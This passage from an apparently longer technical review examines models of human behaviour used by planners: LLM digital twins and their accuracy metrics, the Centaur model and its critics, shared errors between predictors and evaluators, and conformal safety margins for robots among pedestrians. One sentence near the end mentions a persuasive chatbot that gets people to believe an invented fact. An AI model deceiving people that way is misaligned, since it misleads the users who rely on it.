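accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) / (range of the scale).

If three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 5 for all of them is off by two thirds of a point on average. That gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.67/6, or 89%, but the prediction is useless for telling the three people apart. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, even random answers scored 62.9%, an empty profile 73.4% and a full profile 74.8%.

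*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares twins with a predictor that uses no information about the person and predicts the other participants' average answer to each question. In the paper's reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, this predictor reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, and the twins reached 89.0%. The predictor also beat the language models in the paper's three other datasets.

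The twins do predict fairly well which statements people tend to agree with. Across 133 questions from the mega-study, their average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answers. Predicting averages well raises accuracy but not a correlation calculated separately for each question, so the high accuracy scores are compatible with the correlation of 0.197. Ahn and colleagues did not test the interview twins, whose data are not public, so it is unknown how much of their 85% score comes from predicting averages.

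Even the averages were only approximate. On a typical outcome in the mega-study, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would have a similar error.

### Why longer profiles help so little

A twin's errors could be unavoidable, because people are inconsistent. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

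answer = question average + personal tendency + specific reaction + noise.

The personal tendency is how much higher or lower than average someone answers in general. The specific reaction is how that person's answer to a given question differs from what their tendency predicts, and noise is whatever changes between the two occasions. Personal tendencies account for 6.4% of the variation around the question averages, specific reactions for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. Most of this variation is therefore stable but tied to particular questions.

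The twins recovered about a tenth of the specific reactions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%, so these reactions can be predicted with the right information, which a general profile seldom contains. Knowing that someone is outgoing and careful with money may help little in predicting whether they would pay for a particular bicycle. The twins did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on other topics, presumably because the profiles included political views. Ahn and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the profiles lack the necessary information on the other topics or the model fails to use it.

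More detailed profiles improved the predictions somewhat. In the mega-study, predictions from an empty profile explained 0.10% of the variation around the question averages, those from demographic facts explained 2.19%, and those from the full profile explained 4.44%. A simple statistical model explained 9.00% using the same records, but it had also learned from other people's answers to each question.

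Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins more varied but less accurate. A version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues trained on the Twin-2K-500 answers produced 93% of the human spread on a typical question, up from 63%. But it recovered less than half as much of the specific reactions as before, and the typical error in its question averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who checked only the spread of answers would have chosen the worse model.

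### What lost variety costs a planner

Suppose a planner has to set one price for many buyers. Each buyer has a limit, and buys if the price is no higher. The limits follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The human model has the average right but puts the standard deviation at 5. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the planner's estimate of the revenue per buyer at price p is:

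revenue = p · Φ((100 − p) / 5).

Predicted revenue is highest at a price of 90, where the model predicts that 98% of buyers will accept, for about 88 per buyer. With the real spread of 20, only 69% accept, and revenue is about 62 per buyer. The best price would have been 78, which earns about 67. Checking the model's average would not reveal the problem, because the average is correct. The planner raises the price to just below the point where the model predicts many buyers would start to refuse, and that predicted point is too high.

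A spread only a quarter as wide as the real one is extreme, but there are other cases. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave 500 twins a ten-question survey about distrust of the health care system. When asked whether their medical records are kept private, the twins gave answers with a standard deviation of 0.32 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.18 for people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on all ten questions. The human answers came from 400 jurors in Philadelphia in a study published in 2004, so some of the difference may be due to who answered and when.

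Ahn and colleagues found less narrowing on typical questions. The median ratio of model spread to human spread was 0.63 in the mega-study, 0.58 in Twin-2K-500 and 0.49 in a collection of 210 social science experiments. It was 0.99 in a US election survey, where the model was the much older GPT-3. If the same ratios applied to the buyers' limits, the planner would do as follows:

| Model's standard deviation | Price chosen | Expected revenue per buyer | Real revenue per buyer |
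|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (correct) | 78 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| 12.6 (ratio 0.63) | 82 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| 9.8 (ratio 0.49) | 84 | 79.7 | 66.2 |
| 5 (ratio 0.25) | 90 | 88.0 | 62.2 |

At the typical ratios, the planner's forecast is well off, but the planner loses less than 2% of the revenue it could have earned. Moderate narrowing is therefore a small problem for a seller who can tolerate refusals, but a larger one for a company that has based its budget on the forecast.

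Underestimating the variation between people matters much more when rare reactions are dangerous. Suppose passengers take an average of 10 seconds to board a driverless train, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, but the model predicts a standard deviation of 1 second. If the doors close after 13 seconds, the model predicts that about 1 passenger in 740 will still be in the doorway, when the real figure is about 1 in 15. The variation is narrowed about as much as in the third row of the table, but the planner underestimates the danger by a factor of about 50.

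### Which people the twins predict worst

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. One likely reason is that the training data contain more text by or about such people. Another possibility is that moderates give answers closer to the average, which twins tend to predict. If so, people with unusual opinions would get inaccurate twins whatever group they belonged to.

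*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that sells simulated audiences, summarizes work by Wang and others on models prompted to speak as a member of a demographic group. The models often reproduced outsiders' views of the group and made its members too similar to one another. Dahiya attributes much of the lost variety to the training that turns a language model into an agreeable assistant. GPT-3, which predates today's chat assistants, gave answers that varied nearly as much as people's. That fits Dahiya's explanation, though the result comes from only four questions.

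Simulators differ in which groups they predict least accurately. Dahiya's own system clusters merchants by their public writing and trains a separate model for each of 400 clusters. The 50 least accurate clusters had about the same mix of ages, genders and incomes as the whole population. Median accuracy was 0.775 on the same type of measure as in the mega-study, and much of that score could again come from predicting the average answer.

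When prediction errors differ between groups, the same plan can suit some people and fail others. In the health care survey, the twins expressed much less distrust about the quality of their care than the jurors did, averaging 1.42 against 2.64, where 5 is the greatest distrust. A hospital that used such twins to plan a vaccination campaign might expect a leaflet to be enough, and fail to reach the patients who most needed to talk with someone they trust.

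### Centaur and its 160 experiments

A different approach is to train a model on what people do in experiments, in the hope that it learns general patterns of behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment. Most of the experiments study learning and decision-making, for example by having people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

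The team held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. The team measured this by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log P(actual choice), where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialized models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models.

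Centaur also worked on experiments outside its training data. The training data included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices well in a version about magic carpets (0.51, against 0.61 for a specialized model; lower is better). It also handled a task with three options when similar training tasks had only two. In logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately excluded from training, fine-tuning improved Llama's score from 1.92 to 1.65. When Centaur played one of the tasks by itself, its simulated players used the same mixture of strategies as people, so a model trained on behaviour does not always produce simulated people who are too much alike.

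That is good evidence of generalization, but mostly to other laboratory tasks. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards Western, educated and wealthy populations and lack information on age, personality and income. When Peng and colleagues built digital twins with Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it is built on an older model or because the format of the surveys was unfamiliar.

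### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to feed the human model's predictions back into it, so the model must work without real choices to guide it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur can do this. They explain why predicting the next choice well is not enough. Suppose that someone chooses option A 50 times and then, after the rewards change, option B 50 times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. But if the rule has to make the choices itself, it keeps choosing A even after the rewards change.

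Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a task in which the better of two options changed halfway through, it beat Llama at predicting the next choice, but adapted less clearly when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made far more errors than people do. In another slot-machine task, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people, while Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not adjust to how many choices remained. These findings may both be correct, since the two teams used different measures.

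Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in people's previous choices. Without that history, which a planner would not have for a new customer, Centaur did worse than specialized models on some tasks.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four, and did so again when the instructions were replaced with an order to always choose J. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But the second result is ambiguous, because the transcripts still showed what people had done, and a good forecaster might reasonably ignore an order that the participants had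 plainly not followed. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

### Does a predictor need a mechanism?

Some psychologists object to Centaur on more general grounds. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to describe mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) adds that Centaur's 160 tasks are really one task, because in each the model reads the beginning of a story about an experiment and continues it.

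Bowers and colleagues, in a critique whose main title is also *Centaur*, report that Centaur behaved in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. If Bowers and colleagues are right, Centaur's accuracy in familiar experiments does not guarantee that it will avoid absurd predictions elsewhere. Such predictions are a particular concern for a planner because of predictor exploitation.

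High accuracy also doesn't show which explanation of behaviour is correct. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the treasure-hunting task without fine-tuning them on it. Some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur. Models that work in different ways can therefore agree on a familiar task but may disagree on a new one.

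There are good replies to the demand for a mechanism. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and that a simulated participant could be just as useful without explaining anything. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an explicit model of how people choose between products by looking for choices that Centaur predicted and the model missed. The revised model fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people could read its rules. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) cites this use and Centaur's success on unseen tasks as reasons to apply the approach more widely.

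The Centaur researchers had not responded to Liu and Ding's criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the wider research programme was "not refuted", because Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, but that the burden of proof had shifted.

In planning, a mechanism mainly gives a reason to expect predictions to hold in new situations, but that reason can be wrong. In Swamy and colleagues' merging experiments, the assumption that drivers avoid collisions gave correct predictions about one driver and false ones about another. A planner with a black-box predictor lacks even this imperfect guidance and depends more on tests in each new setting.

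### When the tester shares the predictor's errors

Homogenization can also mean that many systems, or many parts of one system, rely on the same model. A company might use one language model to predict its customers, simulate them in training and judge the results. Similarly, the Old Bailey study used one Qwen model as both juror and auditor, and Waymo adapts one foundation model into driver, simulator and critic.

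Suppose that a predictor is wrong in 10% of situations, and so is the evaluator that checks it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of situations, so at most 1% of situations contain an error that the evaluator misses because it is wrong too. If they share nine tenths of their errors, that limit rises to 9%. Measuring each model's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference, because each is still wrong in 10% of situations.

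*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer to a benchmark question when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, though they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so a stronger evaluator may not be more independent than a weak one.

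In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 exam questions, most with ten options. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer.

These are questions of fact and reasoning, and predictions about people may be different. The closest evidence on people is the Reddit study, in which the models agreed with one another more than with the posters. This is consistent with the models sharing mistaken ideas about people, but the study did not test what happens when one model evaluates another.

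A test can still be useful when the simulators used for training and evaluation share a base model. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator exposed weaknesses in an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator, although both simulators were versions of the same language model. In that case, new human data gave the evaluator some independence. Using a different brand of model may give less independence than the different name suggests.

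### Many agents that fail the same person

The consequences also depend on how failures are spread over people. Suppose everyone deals with agents from ten companies, and each agent misjudges 10% of its customers. If the errors are independent, about 65% of people will be misjudged at least once, but almost nobody will be misjudged by all ten. If all the agents use the same predictor and make the same errors, 90% of people will never be misjudged, and the other 10% will be misjudged by every company. The average failure rate is 10% in both cases. The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup are a small example of shared errors.

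There is evidence of this pattern in hiring, where algorithms evaluate people without having to predict their reactions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million job applicants screened by algorithms from a single vendor. Of those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and about 15% of those from Asian candidates went to positions where the screening disadvantaged their racial group by the standards of US employment law.

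*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", which is that building on the same foundation model or training data makes such exclusion worse. Exclusion could also happen because some applicants are weak candidates for all ten jobs, or because some customers are hard for any model to predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) mainly argues that excess agreement can only be measured against an assumption about how much independent models would agree, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the researchers include.

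Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out. They also find that it has mixed effects on people's control over their own outcomes, since a single algorithm is easier to game but can leave people less room to work for a better result.

Nobody appears to have measured this kind of repeated failure in agents that plan around people. A single company could easily overlook it, because if its agent misjudges one customer in ten, its records look the same whether those customers are doing well elsewhere or having the same trouble with every other company. To find out, companies would have to compare records on the same people, which raises privacy problems.

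## A robot among pedestrians: detecting prediction errors in time

A company that compares records afterwards finds its predictor's mistakes only after the system has misjudged people. A delivery robot on a busy sidewalk must detect errors sooner, because it may have only a second or two to slow down. Engineers can prepare for errors by adding a safety margin to every prediction, and they can have the robot check its predictions against what people do. The robots described below query their models of human behaviour when they make a decision. With some changes, the same checks work for conversational agents, including those trained beforehand against a user simulator.

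### A margin from 19 past errors

Conformal prediction is a method that uses past errors to draw a margin around a prediction that holds the truth with a stated probability. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and its engineers have measured how far off 19 such predictions were, in centimetres:

5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 22, 24, 26, 29, 31, 34, 38, 43, 52, 90.

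The 90% margin is the 18th smallest error, 52 cm. The planner keeps the robot at least that far from each predicted position, with extra room for the widths of the robot and the person.

This works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the first 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all of them are put in order. It exceeds 52 cm only if it takes one of the last two places, so it stays within the margin with probability 18/20. In general, with n past errors and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

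k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a short proof of the rule in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the predictor doesn't have to be good, since a bad one gets a wide margin. But the engineers would need at least 99 errors to set a 99% margin. With only 19, the rule would require the 20th smallest error, which does not exist.

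The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the engineers might have collected. About 8% of those sets give a margin that holds less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 errors, the margin would usually hold between 88% and 92% of the time. The 90% is also an average over people. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the margin could hold for 95% of adults and only 45% of children and still hold 90% of the time overall.

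### Why a new plan makes the old errors useless

The engineers measured the 19 errors on pedestrians near a robot that behaved in a particular way. Suppose it drove slowly and kept its distance. With a margin of only 52 cm, the planner can now send it past pedestrians at higher speed and closer range. Some people jump aside or stop, which the predictor did not forecast, so its errors grow. This is plan-induced shift, which *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls endogenous distribution shift.

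Collecting new errors may not solve the problem, because the new margin changes the plan again. Suppose, for example, that when the robot uses a margin of r metres, people react so that the correct margin is 1.5 − r metres. A robot that starts with 0.5 m startles people and needs 1 m. With 1 m, it stays so far away that people walk straight on, and recalibrating on the new errors gives 0.5 m again. However often the engineers recalibrate, the margin will be too small every other time, although 0.75 m would have been correct from the start.

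If people reacted half as strongly, so that the correct margin was 1.125 − r/2, the sequence would be 0.5, 0.88, 0.69, 0.78 and so on, approaching 0.75. More generally, Binny and Dixit prove that repeated recalibration settles if any change in the margin leads, through the robot's plan and people's reactions, to a smaller change in the errors. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. However, its guarantee applies once the process has settled, and the robot has to drive among people before then.

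Huang and colleagues run these rounds in simulation, before the robot moves. At each planning step, the robot drafts a plan, simulates how the crowd would respond, measures the predictor's errors on the simulated crowd, and plans again with the resulting margin. The simulated pedestrians follow ORCA, a standard rule by which everyone picks a velocity that avoids collisions. Like the overly cooperative customers in chat training, they make the robot's task look easier than it is. The margin is correct for people who behave like the simulated pedestrians, but may be too small for someone looking at a phone.

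### Changing the plan in limited steps

A method from November 2025 offers a guarantee for every round, including the early ones. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a margin so wide that the first plan is safe. The robot carries out that plan many times, and the largest prediction error in each run counts as one data point, so the margin covers a whole encounter. From these errors the researchers calculate q, the conformal margin for the current plan. Before changing the plan, they add an allowance for how people might respond to the change:

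new margin = q + β × (size of the change in the plan).

Here β is the most that a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's controls. The formula is circular, because the new plan depends on the new margin. To solve it, the researchers assume that the plan changes only gradually as the margin changes. The allowance is then at most κ times the change in the margin, where κ combines the planner's sensitivity to the margin with people's sensitivity to the robot. When the margin is shrinking, the solution is:

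new margin = (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ).

In one simulation, a quadcopter started with a margin of 8 m, and κ was 0.6. The first round of errors required a margin of only about 1.31 m, but the formula gave (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to about 1.02 m. If the errors require a larger margin than the old one, the rule widens it by more than they require. With an old margin of 1 m and errors that require 1.2 m, it would give 1.5 m.

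There is at least a 95% chance that the recorded data give a margin that keeps the next plan safe in at least 90% of encounters. The researchers chose both percentages. To meet them, they set the margin at a percentile of the errors above the 90th, which is about the 94th with 1,000 runs and the 99th with 200. With fewer than 150 runs, the method gives no margin at these settings. The 95% applies to each update separately, so one update in 20 could be expected to fall short of 90% safety.

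The weakest assumption is that people react gradually. A slight difference in a car's speed may determine whether someone crosses in front of it or waits, which changes their position a few seconds later by metres. β would have to be enormous to cover that. β also grows with the length of the encounter. If a small difference in a pedestrian's position increases by 10% at every step, β over 50 steps is 23 times as large as it would be without that growth. Engineers can estimate β from data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

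The method also keeps the same plan for a whole encounter, while most robots replan continually. On a crowded street, a starting margin wide enough to be safe may leave the robot no way forward, which would bring back the freezing robot problem.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this. With their method, the pedestrian's path stayed within the margin as often as promised. When they recalibrated every round but left out the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had stabilized. When they calibrated just once, coverage also fell to nearly zero, but the car found better routes, so an engineer who judged only by route quality would have preferred the invalid margin.

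The quadcopter test was less revealing because no method had any collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid everyone, so they could avoid collisions even if the first one predicted their movements wrongly. The proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below one third. This test did not meet that condition, but the margin settled anyway. Neither simulation included real people.

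### When a few people do something completely different

The allowance in the November 2025 method limits how far anyone's path can shift. It is also possible to limit how many encounters change. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

One such event is that the error stays within the margin. It follows directly that:

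coverage under the new plan ≥ coverage under the old plan − TV(old errors, new errors).

Suppose a new plan completely changes what pedestrians do in 5% of encounters and leaves the rest unchanged. The distance is then at most 0.05, and a 90% margin still holds at least 85% of the time. Engineers who expect a shift of that size can calibrate the margin for 95%, so that it still holds at least 90% of the time. If the distance might exceed 0.1, this bound cannot guarantee 90%, however wide the margin.

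The bound can be useless if everyone's behaviour changes a little. If every pedestrian steps 10 cm further aside, almost all the errors change and the distance may be close to 1, though adding 10 cm to the margin would solve the problem. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that allows for both small changes in everyone and large changes in a few people. Its method is for shifts caused by something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial encounters for the current density, and the margin allows for the difference between these and real encounters.

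With plan-induced shift, nobody knows the distance until people have encountered the new plan. By then, the engineers have new prediction errors and can recalibrate. The bound is most useful before a small change, for deciding how much extra margin to add.

### Adjusting the margin on the way

A robot can also adjust its margin as it goes. In a simple version, the margin grows by 9 cm whenever a pedestrian ends up outside it and shrinks by 1 cm whenever one stays inside. These changes balance when one prediction in ten fails. As long as the margin stays within reasonable limits, the failure rate therefore approaches 10% in the long run, whatever the crowd does. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses a more refined rule of this type, taken from control engineering, for robots in crowds.

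Such a rule handles plan-induced shift without any assumptions about how people react, but it guarantees only a long-run average. If the robot starts with a margin of 52 cm and needs 1 m, it has to fail six times before the margin is wide enough. The guarantee could also still hold if all of a day's failures occurred in the half hour when a school lets out. Huang and colleagues consider the long warm-up impractical for robots in crowds.

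### How well the model fits the person in view

One walker may follow the model's assumptions exactly while the next ignores them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a quadcopter estimate, while flying, how well its model fitted the person nearby. The model assumes that the person is walking to a known place by the most direct route:

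P(u) is proportional to exp(β · Q(u)),

where u is the person's next step and Q(u) measures how well that step serves the presumed goal. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) When β is 0, every step is equally likely, and when it is large, the predicted person almost always takes the best step. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treated it as the robot's confidence in its model and updated it after every observed step.

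The update can be fast. In an invented example, a person can step towards the goal, to the left or to the right. A confident model gives these steps probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and an unconfident one gives each a third. The robot starts out 90% sure that the confident model is right. If the person steps left, this falls to 21%, and after a second step to the left it is below 1%. The robot now predicts a wide range of positions and keeps its distance. The person would then have to take five steps towards the goal before the robot again favoured the confident model.

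The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one setup, the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. The quadcopter that updated its confidence kept further away from them than versions with fixed high or low confidence, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a place not on the robot's list, this quadcopter was several seconds faster than the fixed versions, without coming any closer to people.

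Recorded pedestrians cannot react to a quadcopter, and the model assumes that real pedestrians would not react either. In use, the robot would treat someone who dodges it as unpredictable and become more cautious, which is usually the safer mistake. It has more trouble with people who behave as the model predicts until the last moment, such as a driver who leaves a turn lane to go straight.

### Surprise as a signal to replan

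Good human drivers also notice when a situation stops developing as expected. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model of this process. The modelled driver assumes that others will follow the rules, for example that an oncoming car will stay in its lane, until there is evidence that they won't. It continually predicts several ways the scene could develop and scores its current plan against them. The worse the plan scores, the more surprise the model adds to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a new one.

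A running total ignores brief disturbances and reacts faster to serious ones. If the threshold is 10 and the total is updated ten times a second, a mild problem that adds 1 each time triggers a new plan after a second, and a serious one that adds 5 does so after 0.2 seconds. The modelled driver is also slow to see things, as people are. In one simulated run at 15 metres per second, it took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking, while its car travelled 9 metres.

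The researchers tuned the model on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third, in which a car fails to yield at an intersection. The model closely reproduced how people responded in driving simulators.

Waymo calls this model ReD, for Reference Driver, and presented it in 2026 as a benchmark for its cars. Engineers can use it to compare how a Waymo car avoids a crash with how a careful, competent human would have, possibly across thousands of scenarios. The company describes ReD as a way to assess its cars, not as an onboard alarm.

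A similar running total could work as an alarm, though, and might have helped before Cruise's collision with the bus. Because the score measures the plan's prospects, prediction errors that don't affect the plan would not set off the alarm. But surprise starts only when people depart from the prediction, so a car that cuts in because it wrongly predicts that the next driver will brake registers no surprise until it is already moving over. The modelled driver also assumes that the other vehicle will not react to it, so the model cannot help choose a merge that depends on a reaction.

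### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector of unfamiliar situations can raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong, because it doesn't have to compare a prediction with an outcome. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that detects similarity to past failures. A person watches a robot's runs, often in simulation, and stops any that look unsafe. The system stores the situation at each stop, and later raises an alarm if the robot's situation is too similar to one of them. A few dozen examples are enough for conformal prediction to set the similarity threshold so that the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of failures.

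This guarantee covers missed failures but not false alarms, so a detector that constantly raises an alarm would satisfy it. Engineers can instead calibrate a detector on normal runs, which limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. In real quadcopter flights, Feldman and colleagues used their alarm to trigger a backup mode that steers towards situations known to be safe. The backup mode changes how the robot flies, so any remaining failures may differ from the stored ones.

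For language models, an unfamiliar input is weak evidence of error. In *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026), Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as when identifying what a customer wants. They measured how far each input was from familiar ones and checked whether that distance, or drift, could separate wrong answers from right ones. They scored this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Drift alone scored 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one.

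Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that looked familiar. Scores based on the model's uncertainty did much better, at about 0.75 and 0.80. But most of these tasks had a correct answer, and confidence was a much poorer guide for the general-purpose models that predicted readers' reactions in Schwager and colleagues' study.

Drift was much better at showing that the inputs as a whole had changed. The researchers fed each detector a stream of inputs that switched to a new source partway through. For the larger model, the detectors noticed the change in the following share of streams, after the average number of inputs in brackets:

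| What the detector tracked | New subject matter | New kinds of request | Familiar requests in new proportions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's highest probability | 97% (22) | 94% (70) | 0% | 5% |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 98% (11) | 98% (6) | 0% | 5% |
| The mix of answers the model gave | 94% (10) | 98% (10) | 99% (36) | 10% |

The fourth column matters most for models of people. If the share of angry customers rises from 5% to 40%, each customer still resembles earlier ones, and only a detector that counts customers of each kind can detect the change. It needs about 36 conversations to do so, and in these tests it gave twice as many false alarms as intended.

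After an alarm, the system became stricter about which questions it answered. On the exam questions, this cut the share of streams in which the smaller model exceeded its 10% error limit from 98% to 44%. For the larger model, the share fell only from 100% to 84%. On one set of customer requests, however, the smaller model exceeded the limit in more streams (38%, up from 20%), even though it answered fewer questions.

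Conformal prediction can mislead here too. With a 10% error target, it produces a set of options that includes the right one at least 90% of the time, and a system might answer only when the set contains a single option. Suppose that this happens for 50 out of 100 inputs, and that all ten sets that miss the right option are among those 50. Then 20% of the system's answers are wrong, even though the guarantee holds. When Saeed and colleagues tried this rule with the same target, 24.5% of the smaller model's answers and 12.1% of the larger model's were wrong under shifted conditions.

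### Logging the predicted reply

A conversational agent can check its predictions against the next reply, as a robot checks its own against a pedestrian's position. A negotiation program that simulates the other side already predicts a reply to every message it sends, so its developers only have to store that prediction before the program sends the message. The timing matters because a language model that has seen the reply can easily explain why it was to be expected. Agents trained against a user simulator make no such predictions in use, but their developers can run the simulator alongside live conversations, much as Chen did with recorded ones.

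Real replies almost never match predicted ones word for word, so the log should contain probabilities for kinds of reply. Suppose the agent predicts an 85% chance that a customer accepts an offer, 10% that they make a counter-offer and 5% that they leave. The usual score is −ln P, where P is the probability the agent gave to what happened. The score is 0.16 if the customer accepts and 3.0 if they leave. If the probabilities are right, such predictions will score 0.52 on average. An average well above that in real conversations means the model is overconfident, even if acceptance is still the most common reply.

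This score covers all predictions equally, while a planner acts on those with the best predicted results. Developers should therefore also compare the expected and actual results of the plans the agent chose. In the earlier negotiation example, an optimistic simulation gave an asking price of $61 a 60% chance of acceptance, when the real chance was 20%. Suppose an alarm goes off if two or fewer of ten such offers succeed. It would go off 1.2% of the time if the simulation were right, but goes off 68% of the time at the real chance. Smaller errors take far longer to find. At $55, where the simulation predicted 64% and the real figure was 60%, detecting the error would take more than a thousand negotiations.

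Some shortfall is normal because of the optimizer's curse, so developers need a baseline. They can get one by letting the agent sometimes choose at random between acceptable plans and measuring how far those plans fall short. Random choices also provide evidence about plans the agent would otherwise never try. The robot car that never merged lacked this kind of evidence.

None of these records would expose a persuasive chatbot that correctly predicts that people will believe an invented fact. Developers have to check separately whether what the agent said is true.

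### Keeping a sample of real people

Cross-simulator tests cannot replace a check with real people, and even a small sample of real people can correct an average prediction. Suppose digital twins predict that 70% of a company's customers will accept an offer. The company makes the offer to 200 customers and 55% accept, but the twins of those 200 had predicted 68%. Subtracting this 13-percentage-point overestimate from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57% for all customers.

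So far, the twins add little value because they barely reduce the number of real participants the company needs. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 behavioural experiments, each with two conditions, and measured how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. The median correlation was 0.028, where 1 would be perfect. The possible saving in participants depends on the square of the correlation, so it was less than 0.1% in the typical experiment. In the best experiment, using the twins was equivalent to adding about 7% more participants.

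Accurate averages did not help. In one experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins reproduced the effect at roughly the right size, but the correlation was 0.003. A human sample can correct the twins' average error but cannot supply the information about individuals that they lack. A company should therefore plan its sample as if it had no twins and not count on any savings.

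The sample also has to match the agent's current situation. A correction measured on one group of people may be wrong for another, and each major update to the agent requires new conversations, just as a robot's prediction errors have to be measured again when its plan changes. Customers who are rare but easy to harm need to make up a larger share of the sample than of the population.

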